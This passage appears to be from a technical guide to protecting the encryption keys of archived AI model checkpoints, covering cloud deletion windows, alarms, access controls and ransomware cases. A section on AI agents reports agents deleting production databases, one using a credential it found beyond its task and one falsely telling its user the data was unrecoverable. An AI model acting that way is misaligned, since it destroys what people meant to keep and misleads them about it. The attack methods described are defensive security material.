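Customers cannot recover a key after it is destroyed, even though Google takes up to 45 days to remove the key material from all its systems. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, the leftover material is in backups that Google can use only to recover a region after a disaster, and Google will not restore an individual key from them. A developer who misses the 30-day deadline by even an hour has therefore lost the key.

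#### Multi-Region keys on AWS

AWS will not delete the primary key of a multi-Region set while any replica exists. The primary is the key that AWS copies to make new replicas, so each set needs one. A developer who wants to remove the primary but keep the replicas must first make one of them the new primary.

Someone can still request the primary's deletion. According to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion*, the primary then stops working and may stay that way indefinitely, because its waiting period starts only after the last replica is deleted. Deleting a primary and one replica takes at least 60 days with default settings (30 for the replica, then 30 for the primary) and at least 14 days with the shortest settings. Meanwhile, a replica not scheduled for deletion keeps working in its own region.

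Replicas offer some protection against a cleanup script that runs in only one region. They offer less against a person or script that has rights in every region and can schedule all the deletions around the same time. The developer can easily replace a deleted replica by copying the primary to that region again.

### Losses with no waiting period

A developer can also lose the use of a key without anyone requesting its deletion. Most of these losses are reversible, but reversing some of them requires a copy or a contact that the developer has kept.

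**Imported key material.** On AWS, an administrator can remove imported key material at any time, and the removal takes effect almost immediately. The owner can also set the material to expire on a given date. AWS's *Delete imported key material* describes removal as a quick and temporary way to stop a key from being used. All cryptographic requests that use the key fail until someone imports the same bytes again.

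That works only if the owner has kept a copy of the key material. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* says that the customer holds "the only failsafe copy". AWS may also be unable to restore imported material after some region-wide failures, such as a total loss of power. A key that has been rotated several times has several pieces of imported material, and removing any one of them disables the whole key. An owner who has kept only five of six pieces cannot restore any checkpoint encrypted under that key.

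A copy of the key material does not protect against deletion of the AWS key itself. AWS ties each symmetric ciphertext to the particular key that made it, so a new key with identical material can't unwrap the old data keys. In Google Cloud, however, the owner can re-import the original key material even after Google has destroyed the key version.

The AWS console has a checkbox that lets key administrators delete the key. Clearing it removes their permission to schedule a deletion, but AWS's *Default key policy* shows that they can still remove imported key material. An administrator who cannot start a 30-day deletion can therefore still make a key with imported material unusable immediately.

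**An AWS key policy can lock an account out of its own key.** The account has access only if the policy grants it. If the policy names a single user and someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key. When someone creates a key, AWS checks that they will be able to change the policy later, but this check can't prevent their user account from being deleted afterward. A less serious problem can occur when access depends on a tag, because AWS denies access as soon as someone changes or removes the tag.

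Lockouts are usually reversible. AWS explains that the developer can find out who the key's administrators were by looking up the last policy change in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. If none of them still has an account, AWS Support can restore access. According to an answer in the forum thread *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, the customer creates a user with a name that AWS specifies, AWS phones the number on the account with a one-time code, and staff confirm that the key is inaccessible. An out-of-date phone number could delay recovering a model. Leaving AWS's default policy statement in place, which lets the account's root user manage the key, avoids most of these problems.

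If someone disconnects an AWS external key store, its keys are unavailable until it is reconnected. If someone instead deletes the key inside the external manager, only a backup there can restore it. The AWS console may still show the key as enabled while every request fails, because the key's state doesn't change. Decrypting the checkpoints requires both the external key and the half that AWS holds, so the developer also loses the checkpoints if AWS deletes its half.

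Closing an AWS account makes its keys inaccessible immediately. Customers have 90 days to reopen the account through AWS support, after which AWS deletes its contents. They may have less time in practice, because AWS must receive any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure.

Google Cloud gives project owners 30 days to restore a project after someone shuts it down. This limit applies to everything in the project, so a key with a 120-day waiting period may be recoverable for only 30 days. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that some services may need up to 36 hours to work fully again and that Cloud Storage may delete files much sooner than 30 days. A bucket with soft delete turned off may lose its files immediately. If the keys and checkpoints are in the same project, the developer could recover every key but still lose the checkpoints.

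Cancelling an Azure subscription disables its services, and Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before deleting the data, according to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*. Restoring a deleted vault brings back its keys but not the role assignments that let jobs use them, so checkpoint restores stay blocked until someone recreates those assignments. More developers will meet this problem because Microsoft has made role-based access the default for new vaults, starting with the February 2026 version of its API.

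### The waiting period as time to notice

A waiting period helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. Suppose a team reviews its keys every R days, the waiting period is W days, and someone requests a deletion at a random time between two reviews. The next review is then equally likely to fall at any point in the following R days. If W is shorter than R, the chance that the key is gone before anyone looks is

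1 − W/R.

With a review every 30 days and a 7-day period, this is 1 − 7/30, or about 77%.

Even that is optimistic, because a review on the last evening leaves no time to act. Someone has to find out what the key protects, reach a person with the right to cancel the deletion, and get it cancelled. If this takes three days, the scheduled deletion must be noticed within the first four days of a 7-day waiting period.

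| Chance of losing the key | 7-day period | 30-day period | 90-day period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 7 days | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Review every 30 days | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| Review every 90 days | 96% | 70% | 3% |

A team can be sure of catching every deletion only if the waiting period is at least as long as the review interval plus the response time. AWS limits the waiting period to 30 days, so a team that needs three days to respond has to review its AWS keys at least every 27 days.

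Reviewers can also miss a deletion. If each monthly review has an 80% chance of spotting it, the chance of losing the key is 28% with a 30-day period and about 1% with a 90-day period. The risk falls mainly because the longer period includes two or three reviews, while the shorter one includes at most one.

Real deletions don't happen at random times either. *Protecting Your AWS KMS Keys*, a blog post, gives the hypothetical example of a developer who accidentally schedules a production key for deletion on a Friday afternoon, with a 7-day waiting period. The production team notices on Tuesday, with three days left to find the cause and cancel the deletion. An attacker could schedule a deletion the day after a review.

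During a live training run, failed saves will usually reveal a key's deletion within a day or so, but a deletion that affects only archived checkpoints is likely to go unnoticed for much longer. If people open an archived checkpoint at random times, about once every six months on average, the chance that anyone tries to open it during the waiting period is about 4% for 7 days, 15% for 30 days and 48% for 120 days, the longest period Google allows.

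### Alarms

An alarm on deletion requests cuts the time to notice one from weeks to minutes. AWS writes an entry in CloudTrail when someone schedules a key for deletion and another when it destroys the key. Google Cloud publishes a log filter that matches every request to destroy a key version. Requests to delete checkpoint keys should be rare enough for a person to check each one on the day it arrives.

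A second alarm can watch for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion, which suggest that somebody still needs it. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* shows how to build one by searching the log for the error message that such attempts produce. It has some gaps:

- The email reports that the alarm has gone off but does not name the key. Someone has to look it up in CloudTrail.
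- AWS sends an email when the alarm switches on. If repeated attempts to use one key keep it on, attempts to use a second key produce no new email.
- The search is for keys pending deletion, so the removal of imported key material needs an alarm of its own. So does its approaching expiry.
- Nothing in AWS can detect someone encrypting with a downloaded public key.

Since archived checkpoints go months without a read, the developer should test their wrapping keys regularly. A job can unwrap one test data key under each wrapping key every day and alert staff if any unwrap fails. This check catches deletions, lockouts, disconnected key stores and missing external keys. On AWS, the wrapping key's policy can restrict the job to data keys that carry a particular label, so a thief who steals the job's credentials can unwrap only the test keys.

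Alarms should run outside whatever they monitor. Deleting an Azure vault also deletes its Event Grid subscriptions, which developers use to send alerts about vault events, so an alarm that relies on them could disappear too. Sending the logs to a separate account, and the alerts to people other than the key administrators, also makes it harder for one person to delete a key unnoticed.

### Controls on the right to delete

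More people can usually delete keys than a developer expects. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026) says that if an account uses ordinary access policies for its keys, anyone with general administrator access or full access to the KMS can schedule their deletion. Automated tools that create and remove cloud resources often have this access too. A first step is to deny deletion to all of these people and tools, and allow it only to a role that people take on specifically to delete keys.

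The right to cancel a key's deletion can be given to more people than the right to delete a key. On AWS and Google Cloud, a key is disabled when its deletion is cancelled, so someone who can only cancel deletions can't use that right to open a checkpoint. Giving the whole on-call team the right to cancel shortens the response time in the calculation above. AWS's default policy instead gives both rights to the same administrators.

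#### Minimum periods

AWS has a policy condition that restricts which waiting periods people may request. Putting it in the key's own policy offers little protection, because key administrators can rewrite that policy. It offers more protection in a service control policy, a rule that an organization sets above the level of its individual accounts. *Protecting Your AWS KMS Keys* includes a service control policy that rejects any request for fewer than 30 days. These policies do not apply to the organization's management account, so the keys should be in another account.

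Google Cloud lets an organization impose a minimum waiting period of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* says that the minimum applies only to new keys, so a developer who introduces it must also find and replace older keys that have shorter waiting periods. The Azure equivalent is an organization-wide policy that requires purge protection.

These limits don't stop someone from closing the whole account. AWS caps how many accounts an organization can close in 30 days, but the cap is never below ten, so it won't protect the one account that holds the keys. The developer has to restrict who can close accounts. On Google Cloud, a "lien" on a project blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien.

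#### More than one person

Google Cloud can require people to disable a key version before scheduling its destruction. If no role has permission to do both, destroying a key takes two people. Google's standard administrator role won't work for this, so the developer has to define custom roles. Disabling the key first also tests whether anything still needs it, since whatever does will start to fail while the key is easy to restore. Google advises leaving a key disabled for at least one full cycle of whatever uses it, which for a quarterly process means until the next run succeeds.

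AWS has no such requirement and lets users schedule the deletion of an enabled key. A developer can get a similar result with an access system that grants the deletion role for an hour at a time, after a second person approves. The approver should see which checkpoints depend on the key, because an approval based only on the key's name adds little protection.

On Azure, the developer can assign the rights to delete and purge keys to different people, which Microsoft compares to a quorum. In Managed HSM, however, the Crypto Officer role can both recover and purge keys. Purge protection is the safer control there because it doesn't depend on who holds which role.

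### When a key has to go quickly

The KMS stops unwrapping data keys as soon as the developer disables the wrapping key or schedules its deletion. Waiting 30 days to destroy the wrapping key therefore gives a thief who copied the files no extra access, unless the thief can cancel the deletion and enable the key, or get someone else to. Destroying the wrapping key sooner would not help against a thief who already has the unencrypted data key.

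The safest sequence is for the developer to use a new key to re-wrap the data keys it still needs, then disable the old key and remove permission to re-enable it from anyone who might be compromised. The developer can delete the old key after confirming that the restores work.

Legal erasure is harder because the law may require the data to be gone, and a disabled key can be enabled again. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization normally has one month to act on a person's request for erasure, extendable by two months in complex cases. A court could also order a developer to destroy a model by a certain date. With Google's default settings, removing the last backup of a key can take up to 75 days from the request to delete the key. A 120-day waiting period can extend this to 165 days, which is still within the 180 days that Google Cloud allows itself for deleting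 customer data in general. A developer would need legal advice on whether a key that survives only in a provider's backups counts as erased.

A developer can erase a checkpoint sooner by deleting every copy of its wrapped data key. Finding them all is difficult, especially if each replica and backup is stored with its own copy. Developers who import their own key material can also erase a checkpoint quickly. On AWS, they delete the imported material and destroy their own copies. On Google Cloud, they can use an import-only key with a waiting period of zero. But an attacker, or someone acting by mistake, can delete the key material just as quickly.

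It is better to create separate wrapping keys for archived checkpoints and for data that the developer may have to erase on demand. The keys for erasable data can have short waiting periods. The keys for archived checkpoints should have the longest period available, which is 30 days on AWS, 120 on Google Cloud, and 90 on Azure with purge protection. If a court later orders the destruction of one of those models, the developer can delete its files and wrapped data keys first, so that the wrapping key has nothing left to decrypt during its waiting period.

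## Avoiding accidental destruction of keys to archived checkpoints

Crypto-shredding, or deliberately destroying a key, is a recognized way to erase data and may be the only practical way to erase data in the cloud. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US government's guide to wiping storage, calls this cryptographic erase. According to the July 2025 draft, it typically takes a fraction of a second and leaves the stored data untouched. Destroying a wrapping key also works. The final version, which replaced the 2014 edition that September, expanded the range of keys organizations may use for this and clarified when keys managed elsewhere may be acceptable.

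Deleting a key by mistake destroys access to the data as quickly and completely as deleting it on purpose. If one wrapping key covers an archive of 40 models, one mistaken deletion makes all 40 unreadable, even though every file's size, hash and replicas are unchanged. NIST's draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if someone has backed up or escrowed the key, since the surviving copy could be used to recover the data. An archive's owner wants such a copy to survive for the same reason.

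The loss is also easy to miss. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that losing a wrapping key has no effect on the encrypted data until the key is next needed, which for an archived checkpoint may be a year later.

### Why archives have to stay readable

Researchers need old checkpoints to reproduce published results and to investigate how a model behaved in the past. If a developer finds a dangerous behavior in its current model, it can run earlier checkpoints to see when the behavior appeared. Retraining is a poor substitute because sixty days of the cluster in the running example cost $43.2 million, and a repeated run rarely produces exactly the same weights.

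Courts and regulators may also require a developer to keep a model. Google Cloud warns that destroying a key before a retention period ends may violate the retention requirements, even if the encrypted files remain. In US federal courts, a judge can penalize a party that lost electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, if the evidence can't be replaced. Locking a checkpoint's files against deletion doesn't protect the key, so a legal hold on the checkpoint has to cover its wrapping key and wrapped data keys too.

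In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to make past models available again and to keep research on them possible, and it cited the models' own welfare as a more speculative reason. The commitment does not mention optimizer states, intermediate checkpoints or keys, but losing the only key to a model's weights would break it, just as deleting the files would.

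Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, adds an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, and a promise to try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist. That promise partly addresses thezvi's criticism in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the task. A successor would need working keys as well as the files. Nobody can export a wrapping key made inside a cloud KMS, so Anthropic or its administrators would have to re-wrap the data keys for the successor before the cloud account closed.

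A model can be retired without being deleted. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept that model available as an exception, but The Decoder notes that it made no similar commitment for future models. Once a model is retired and nothing routinely loads its weights, the key to those weights may go unused for years, and an administrator may think it is no longer needed.

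### How keys get destroyed by mistake

Many accidental deletions start with a clean-up of unused keys. In *Now you can easily check the last use of AWS KMS keys*, the engineer nonPi (2026) recommends deleting unnecessary keys because their small charges add up. AWS charges $1 a month for a key, or up to $3 after rotations, so keeping one for ten years costs at most $360. AWS offers a sample clean-up script that lists keys unused for a chosen number of days, along with every key that has no recorded use. An archive key is likely to be near the top of any such list.

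After a rotation, old key versions can look obsolete because new data no longer uses them. Suppose a team rotates a Google Cloud key every quarter and a script destroys all but the newest three versions. If a checkpoint is encrypted just before a rotation, the script will destroy the version it needs about six months later, at the third rotation. Teams also have a small financial reason to destroy old versions, since Google does not charge for destroyed ones. When AWS rotates a key automatically, it keeps the old versions for as long as the key exists, but some teams rotate by creating a new key and moving the old key's alias to it. The old key then has no alias and encrypts no new data, though every earlier checkpoint still depends on it.

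Infrastructure scripts can delete a key together with the project it was made for. Many teams describe their cloud resources in configuration files, and a tool such as Terraform creates and deletes resources to match those files. If an engineer deletes the configuration folder for a finished training run, the tool will normally request deletion of the run's wrapping key, even if the checkpoints have since moved to an archive elsewhere. Terraform has a setting that blocks the deletion of a given resource, but it only works while it remains in the files, so deleting the folder removes that protection too. Archive keys are safer in a separate account that no project's scripts can access.

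When people leave, the developer may no longer know what a key is for. The last person who knew that a key named something like "exp-tmp-3" decrypts the weights of a released model may have left two years before a clean-up of old keys. A label on the key can prevent this if it names the archive, the team (not a person) that owns it, and the reason for keeping it.

Developers that run their own HSMs can also lose keys when they switch to a different HSM model. Keys can't be read out of an HSM, so moving them requires a transfer method that both the old and new models support, and vendors often support transfers only between their own products. Without such a method, the team must re-wrap every data key under a key in the new HSM while the old one still works. If the team wipes the old devices before finishing this, it won't be able to decrypt the remaining checkpoints.

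### Cases that involved keys

Public accounts of keys destroyed by mistake are rare, and the known ones come from databases and secrets stores rather than AI archives. One example is the Vault user whose key version Google could not recover after 24 hours.

A better-documented case shows that software may delete the data itself when a key disappears. On 29 January 2019, a DNS failure disrupted access to many Microsoft services. During the failure, an automated Azure process that acted when customers removed their own encryption keys from Key Vault dropped live SQL databases. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) quotes Microsoft telling customers that it was restoring each database from a copy less than five minutes old. Customers lost the transactions made between the copy and the deletion. Microsoft waived two months of charges for the restored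 databases and three for the originals.

This can happen even if nobody deletes a key, because the process treated an outage as a decision by the customer. Google Cloud also warns that destroying a key can in some cases permanently delete the resources it encrypts. A developer should therefore check what its storage service does with files when their key is unavailable or destroyed, and keep a copy that no such process can delete.

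Old keys can also stay in use for longer than people expect. Microsoft describes an Azure database whose transaction log still contained sections encrypted under the old key 16 days after the switch to a new one. The log moves to the new key only as new entries replace old ones, and this database was almost idle and sometimes switched off. An archive is an extreme case because nothing rewrites it unless somebody does so deliberately.

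### Deletions by AI agents

AI coding agents have deleted production data several times since 2025. These cases did not involve encryption keys, but they show how quickly an agent with broad access can destroy something its user meant to keep.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that in April 2026 an agent running in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent found an AWS access credential in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups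 too.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups recovered only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a finished season was lost after an agent was given access to the production server.

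An agent told to reduce cloud costs could make the same kind of mistake with keys by requesting the deletion of those that look unused. The waiting period would give people days or weeks to cancel, which the owner of the database wiped in nine seconds did not have. But an agent could also remove imported key material, purge a key from an unprotected Azure vault, or delete the database that holds the wrapped data keys, and none of these actions has a required waiting period. Agents that manage infrastructure should not have permission to do any of this to archive keys. They also shouldn't be able to find another credential with that permission, which is how the PocketOS agent got in.

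### What last-use tracking can and can't show

In April 2026, AWS announced that its KMS records when each key was last used, and that a policy can block the deletion of recently used keys. This is intended to prevent accidental deletion, but it protects keys in regular use better than the keys to archives, which may go unused for long periods.

AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* explains that the usage record for a key contains only the last successful cryptographic operation, with a delay of up to an hour. The record doesn't include decrypting files with a data key that software already holds, because that doesn't involve KMS. AWS tracks each copy of a multi-Region key separately, so a backup copy in a second region can look unused while the primary is in daily use.

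AWS began tracking key use on 23 April 2026 in most regions, and earlier use does not appear. When nonPi checked a key created a year before, the console showed no use since tracking began. Developers have to search CloudTrail for earlier use. AWS keeps that event history for 90 days, so older events are available only if the developer had already set up longer storage.

#### The 365-day rule

AWS's sample policy blocks requests to disable or delete a key used in the past 365 days. nonPi tested a 90-day version, and it prevented them from disabling the key. Without such a policy, the console shows when the key was last used but still lets the user disable or delete it.

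A 365-day rule currently protects the key to an archive last opened 400 days ago, but only because AWS has not tracked key use for long enough. According to AWS, if an older key has not been used since tracking began, its count starts on the day tracking began. On 5 December 2026, this key therefore has a count of 226 instead of 400, and the rule blocks its deletion. On 24 April 2027, the count will reach 366 for every older key still unused since tracking began, and they will all lose protection. A developer who tests the rule this winter will see it block deletion and may not notice the change in April. Under a 90-day rule, these keys lost protection on 23 July 2026.

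Even in the long run, the rule leaves rarely read archives exposed for much of the time. If people open an archive at random times, once every m days on average, the share of the time during which a rule of T days does not protect its key is

e^(−T/m).

| Average time between reads | Unprotected under a 90-day rule | Unprotected under a 365-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | Under 1% |
| 6 months | 61% | 14% |
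| 1 year | 78% | 37% |
| 3 years | 92% | 72% |

A fixed yearly read is only slightly safer, because if it happens a week late, the key is unprotected for most of that week.

#### Adapting the rule to archives

It is simpler to block all requests to delete archive keys, regardless of when the keys were last used. The block should be in a policy that the key's administrators can't edit, so that anyone who wants to delete the key has to ask someone else to change the policy. That second person can then ask what the key is for.

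The daily unwrapping test described earlier also helps. Each successful test counts as a use, so an archive key that passes every day never approaches 365 days without use. If the test job breaks, the developer has about a year to repair it before the rule stops protecting the key. For multi-Region keys, the job has to run in every region. However, daily testing gives every key a recent last-use date, so the developer can no longer use those dates to identify unnecessary keys.

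The sample policy also has a security drawback because it blocks disabling keys as well as deleting them. If a thief gets access to a key that was used yesterday, the security team can't disable it until someone rewrites the policy. Disabling is reversible, so the rule should block only deletion.

Google Cloud's usage tracking lists the resources that each key version protects, but it may omit checkpoints that the developer's software encrypted before uploading. Google says its checks cannot guarantee that a key version is no longer needed.

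### Retiring an old key safely

Both providers advise disabling a key before deleting it, to find out whether anything still needs it. This is not enough for an archive, because its key may go unused for a year. Before deleting the old key, the developer should move the archive to a new key and confirm that the new key decrypts it.

Suppose a team reads an archived checkpoint every March for a safety review, most recently in March 2026. Its data keys are wrapped under an old AWS key that the team wants to retire. AWS has no record of that key being used, because the last read was before tracking began. The team could proceed as follows.

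1. **Map every archive to its key versions, starting on 7 December 2026.** The team works from the stored files, not from the list of keys, and finds out which wrapping key each wrapped data key needs. It includes backups and copies in other regions. The old key may turn out to protect several archives besides the one that the team reads in March.
2. **Re-wrap the data keys under a current key.** The KMS can re-wrap a data key in a single operation, so the plain data key never leaves the service. Even 5,000 data keys take only seconds. The team stores the new wrapped data keys beside every copy of the files and keeps the old ones for now. If the storage service adds a second layer of encryption under the old key, that layer has to move too.
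3. **Prove that the checkpoint opens with the new key.** The team restores all 14 TB on a machine that has no permission to use the old key and no cached data keys, then compares the hashes. At one gigabyte a second this takes about four hours. Unwrapping a single data key would not be a sufficient test if each piece has its own.
4. **Disable the old key on 14 December 2026.** It should stay disabled for longer than the longest gap between uses. For a yearly read, 400 days allows for a review that happens a month late, and takes the team to 18 January 2028.
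5. **Watch for failures.** CloudTrail records each attempt to use the disabled key as a "DisabledException". The team needs an alert for these, because nobody may look at the log before the 90-day history expires. If one appears, the team enables the key, re-wraps whatever it missed, and starts the 400 days again. The review in March 2027 should succeed without touching the old key.
6. **Schedule the deletion on 18 January 2028.** With a 30-day waiting period, AWS destroys the key on about 17 February.

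The process takes a little over 14 months and costs at most $45 in charges for the old key. A rule against deleting recently used keys fits this process only if it still allows the team to disable them. According to AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage*, re-wrapping counts as a use of both keys, so step 2 restarts the count of days since the old key was last used. Under AWS's sample policy, which also blocks disabling, the team could not disable the old key until December 2027. If the rule covers only deletion, the count passes 365 before the team reaches step 6. The daily test should stop using the old key before step 4, or it would set off the alert in step 5 every day.

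The 400 days are less reassuring if reads happen at random times instead of every March. With an average of one read a year, there is a 33% chance that nobody opens the archive in that time, and it would take about three years to be 95% sure of at least one read. The team can avoid this wait by testing every known use of the archive once, soon after disabling the old key.

Re-wrapping a data key does not help against a thief who already has the key in plaintext. If the team suspects such a theft, it has to re-encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key and delete the old ciphertext, although the thief can still decrypt any files already copied.

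The team can also stop after step 5 and leave the old key disabled indefinitely, for no more than $36 a year. A thief with old copies of the files and wrapped data keys could not decrypt the files unless someone re-enabled the key. For most archives, that risk is easier to control than the risk that the team missed a checkpoint in step 1, so the team should delete the key only for a specific reason, such as a duty to erase the data it protects.

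## Guarding against attackers who delete or replace keys

An intruder can ruin an encrypted archive by attacking the key instead of the files. If one wrapping key covers 40 archived checkpoints of 14 TB each, a single request to delete it makes all 560 TB unreadable. Ordinary ransomware reads every file and writes it back encrypted. At 1 GB per second, that would take about six and a half days for the same archive, and the traffic might set off an alarm. Deleting a key moves no data. It also requires no permission to decrypt, so strict rules about who may read the weights don't prevent the attack.

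An attacker may destroy the developer's own wrapping key. This suits a saboteur, such as a hostile state or an angry employee, better than an extortionist, who cannot sell the key back after destroying it.

An attacker can lock the owner out of a key without deleting it, usually by rewriting the policy that governs who can use it. Vectra AI's *Cloud Native Ransomware* treats this lockout as a separate method. The attacker can offer to reverse it for payment. AWS Support checks the owner's identity by phone before restoring access, but this may not help the owner because an intruder with full control may have changed the number on the account.

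In a re-keying attack, the attacker encrypts the developer's files again under a different key. Encrypting a checkpoint beforehand doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can overwrite the ciphertext can add another layer of encryption to it. The developer's wrapping key still works for the inner layer, but it can't remove the attacker's outer layer.

### The Storm-0501 attack

In August 2025, Microsoft published the most detailed account of an attack involving cloud keys. The attacker was an extortion group Microsoft calls Storm-0501, which had used ordinary ransomware against US school districts in 2021 and later against healthcare organizations. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries had separate Windows networks and separate Azure tenants (a tenant is an organization's own set of cloud identities and resources). Only one tenant had Microsoft's device monitoring, and many devices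 were not monitored.

Microsoft's report begins after the group had taken control of one subsidiary's network. The group tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but multifactor authentication and other sign-in rules stopped it. It then moved to another subsidiary's network and found a non-human account that had the highest administrative role in a second tenant and no second factor registered. The company synchronized passwords from its own servers to the cloud, so the group could reset the account's password locally and then register its own second factor.

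As the tenant's top administrator, the group added a back door that let it sign in as almost any user, and made itself the owner of all the company's Azure subscriptions. It mapped the storage, the backups and their protections, then copied data out to its own servers. Next, it deleted disk snapshots, restore points, backup containers and as many storage accounts as it could. Some deletions failed because of resource locks and immutability policies, which block changes to stored data. The group removed some of these protections and deleted more.

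Some storage was still protected. The group created a new key in the victim's tenant, used it to encrypt what was left, and then deleted the key. Deleting it achieved little, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. The group then used a compromised employee account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

Recovering the key would have restored only the data the group had encrypted. The 90-day period did not cover the storage accounts and backups the group had deleted, and the company could not take back the copies the group held. Microsoft doesn't report how much data the company lost or whether it paid.

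It is also unclear how much data the group re-keyed. Datadog's *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026) explains that the Azure feature Microsoft names applies a new key only to data written afterward. To encrypt existing files with the new key, the group would have had to overwrite them, or copy them and delete the originals. An immutability policy still in force should have prevented overwriting and deletion, so some of the protected data may have stayed readable.

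An AI developer in the same position could also have lost the secrecy of its weights. If it had kept its wrapping keys in the same tenant as its checkpoints, an intruder who owned every subscription could have granted itself permission to use those keys.

### Codefinger and customer-supplied keys

Storm-0501's key was recoverable because the group had created it inside the victim's tenant. Earlier that year, researchers had disclosed attacks that used keys the cloud provider never stored.

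Since 2014, Amazon S3 has let customers supply their own encryption key with each upload (a feature called SSE-C). S3 encrypts the file and then discards the key. The logs keep only a fingerprint of the key, and nobody can work out the key from it. On 13 January 2025, Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) disclosed that a group it named Codefinger was using stolen AWS credentials to encrypt victims' files this way. The group set the files to be deleted within seven days and left ransom notes warning victims not to change any permissions. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found no way to recover the files without the group's key.

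Halcyon knew of two victims and, according to The Record's *‘Codefinger’ hackers encrypting Amazon cloud storage buckets*, had no further information about who the attackers were. The technique seems to have spread beyond those two cases. Hackread's *Mass Ransomware Campaign Hits S3 Buckets Using Stolen AWS Keys* describes a collection of 1,229 stolen AWS credentials, some no longer active, and ransom demands of 0.3 bitcoin, then about $25,000.

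In *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025), AWS security staff report a rise in attackers overwriting files with versions encrypted under new keys. They say automatic countermeasures stopped a high percentage of attempts, but acknowledge that AWS can't reliably distinguish an attacker with valid credentials from a customer.

In April 2026, AWS turned SSE-C off by default for new storage buckets, the containers that hold S3 files. It also turned SSE-C off for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted with it. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* lists Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates as exceptions. Few customers are likely to miss SSE-C, which never caught on, according to a commentary published by the Cloud Security Alliance.

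The new default stops an attacker who can only read and write files, but one who can change a bucket's encryption settings can turn the feature back on. An older account that contains even one file encrypted with a customer-supplied key may still have the feature enabled in all its existing buckets. Azure still supported a similar feature in June 2026, according to Datadog, which knew of no attacks that had used it. Uploads that use Azure's feature look the same as ordinary ones in its storage logs, so a developer can't rely on those logs to trigger an alarm.

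### Which methods attackers have used

In November 2025, Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* sorted attacks on S3 into five variants. Two had been used in real attacks, and one of those two does not involve keys.

| Method | Seen in real attacks by November 2025? | Can the victim recover the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt under an ordinary KMS key in the attacker's account, then schedule its deletion | No, only a 2019 demonstration | Perhaps, if AWS steps in during the waiting period |
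| Encrypt under a customer-supplied key | Yes, by Codefinger | No |
| Copy the files out and delete the originals | Yes, by a group called Bling Libra in 2024 | No key is involved |
| Encrypt under a KMS key with imported key material | No | No, once the material expires or the attacker removes it |
| Encrypt under a key in an external key store | No, only a 2024 demonstration | No |

Trend Micro considers the first method unlikely because AWS makes the attacker wait at least seven days, and its support staff might recover the key in that time. The method that uses imported key material avoids this delay. *Simulating Ransomware with AWS KMS* (2025) demonstrated this method and found that AWS can't recover deleted key material.

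Datadog counts four methods on Azure, and attackers have used two of them. One is Storm-0501's. The BlackCat group used the other in 2023, when it downloaded files, encrypted them with its own software and uploaded them again. There are no reported cases of attackers using the most efficient method, which puts a whole storage account under a new key with one settings change. Datadog finds it surprising that they have preferred a more laborious one. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that a method is impractical, so developers should also defend against methods that have only been demonstrated.

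### AI systems as targets in 2026

No AI developer has publicly reported losing checkpoints to an attack on its keys. The closest case involves JADEPUFFER, an attacker that the security company Sysdig describes as an AI agent that carries out most of an attack by itself. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and deployed ransomware designed to target AI systems. The ransomware looks for about 180 types of file, including the common checkpoint formats. The attacker could not reach the host machine at first, but it repeatedly rewrote its scripts and had a working method in under six minutes.

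This ransomware encrypts files with its own key and leaves cloud keys alone. Clark found no sign that the attacker had copied any data, so a victim with a good backup would have had little reason to pay.

It is uncertain how much damage JADEPUFFER had done by then. The first report from Sysdig mentions a "jail" and a "captured artifact", which suggests the target was a decoy set up to observe attackers. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports a colleague's view that a person was still directing the AI, and not very skillfully. The operator had not stored the decryption keys in that first attack, so a victim who paid would have recovered nothing.

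By September 2026, attacks linked to JADEPUFFER had reached cloud storage. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, describe how attackers used compromised software identities to delete Azure resources and collect credentials. In one 18-hour intrusion, the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). Defenders should not count on intruders being slow, since Clark reports that the agent in the first JADEPUFFER attack diagnosed and fixed a failure in 31 seconds.

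### What immutable storage protects

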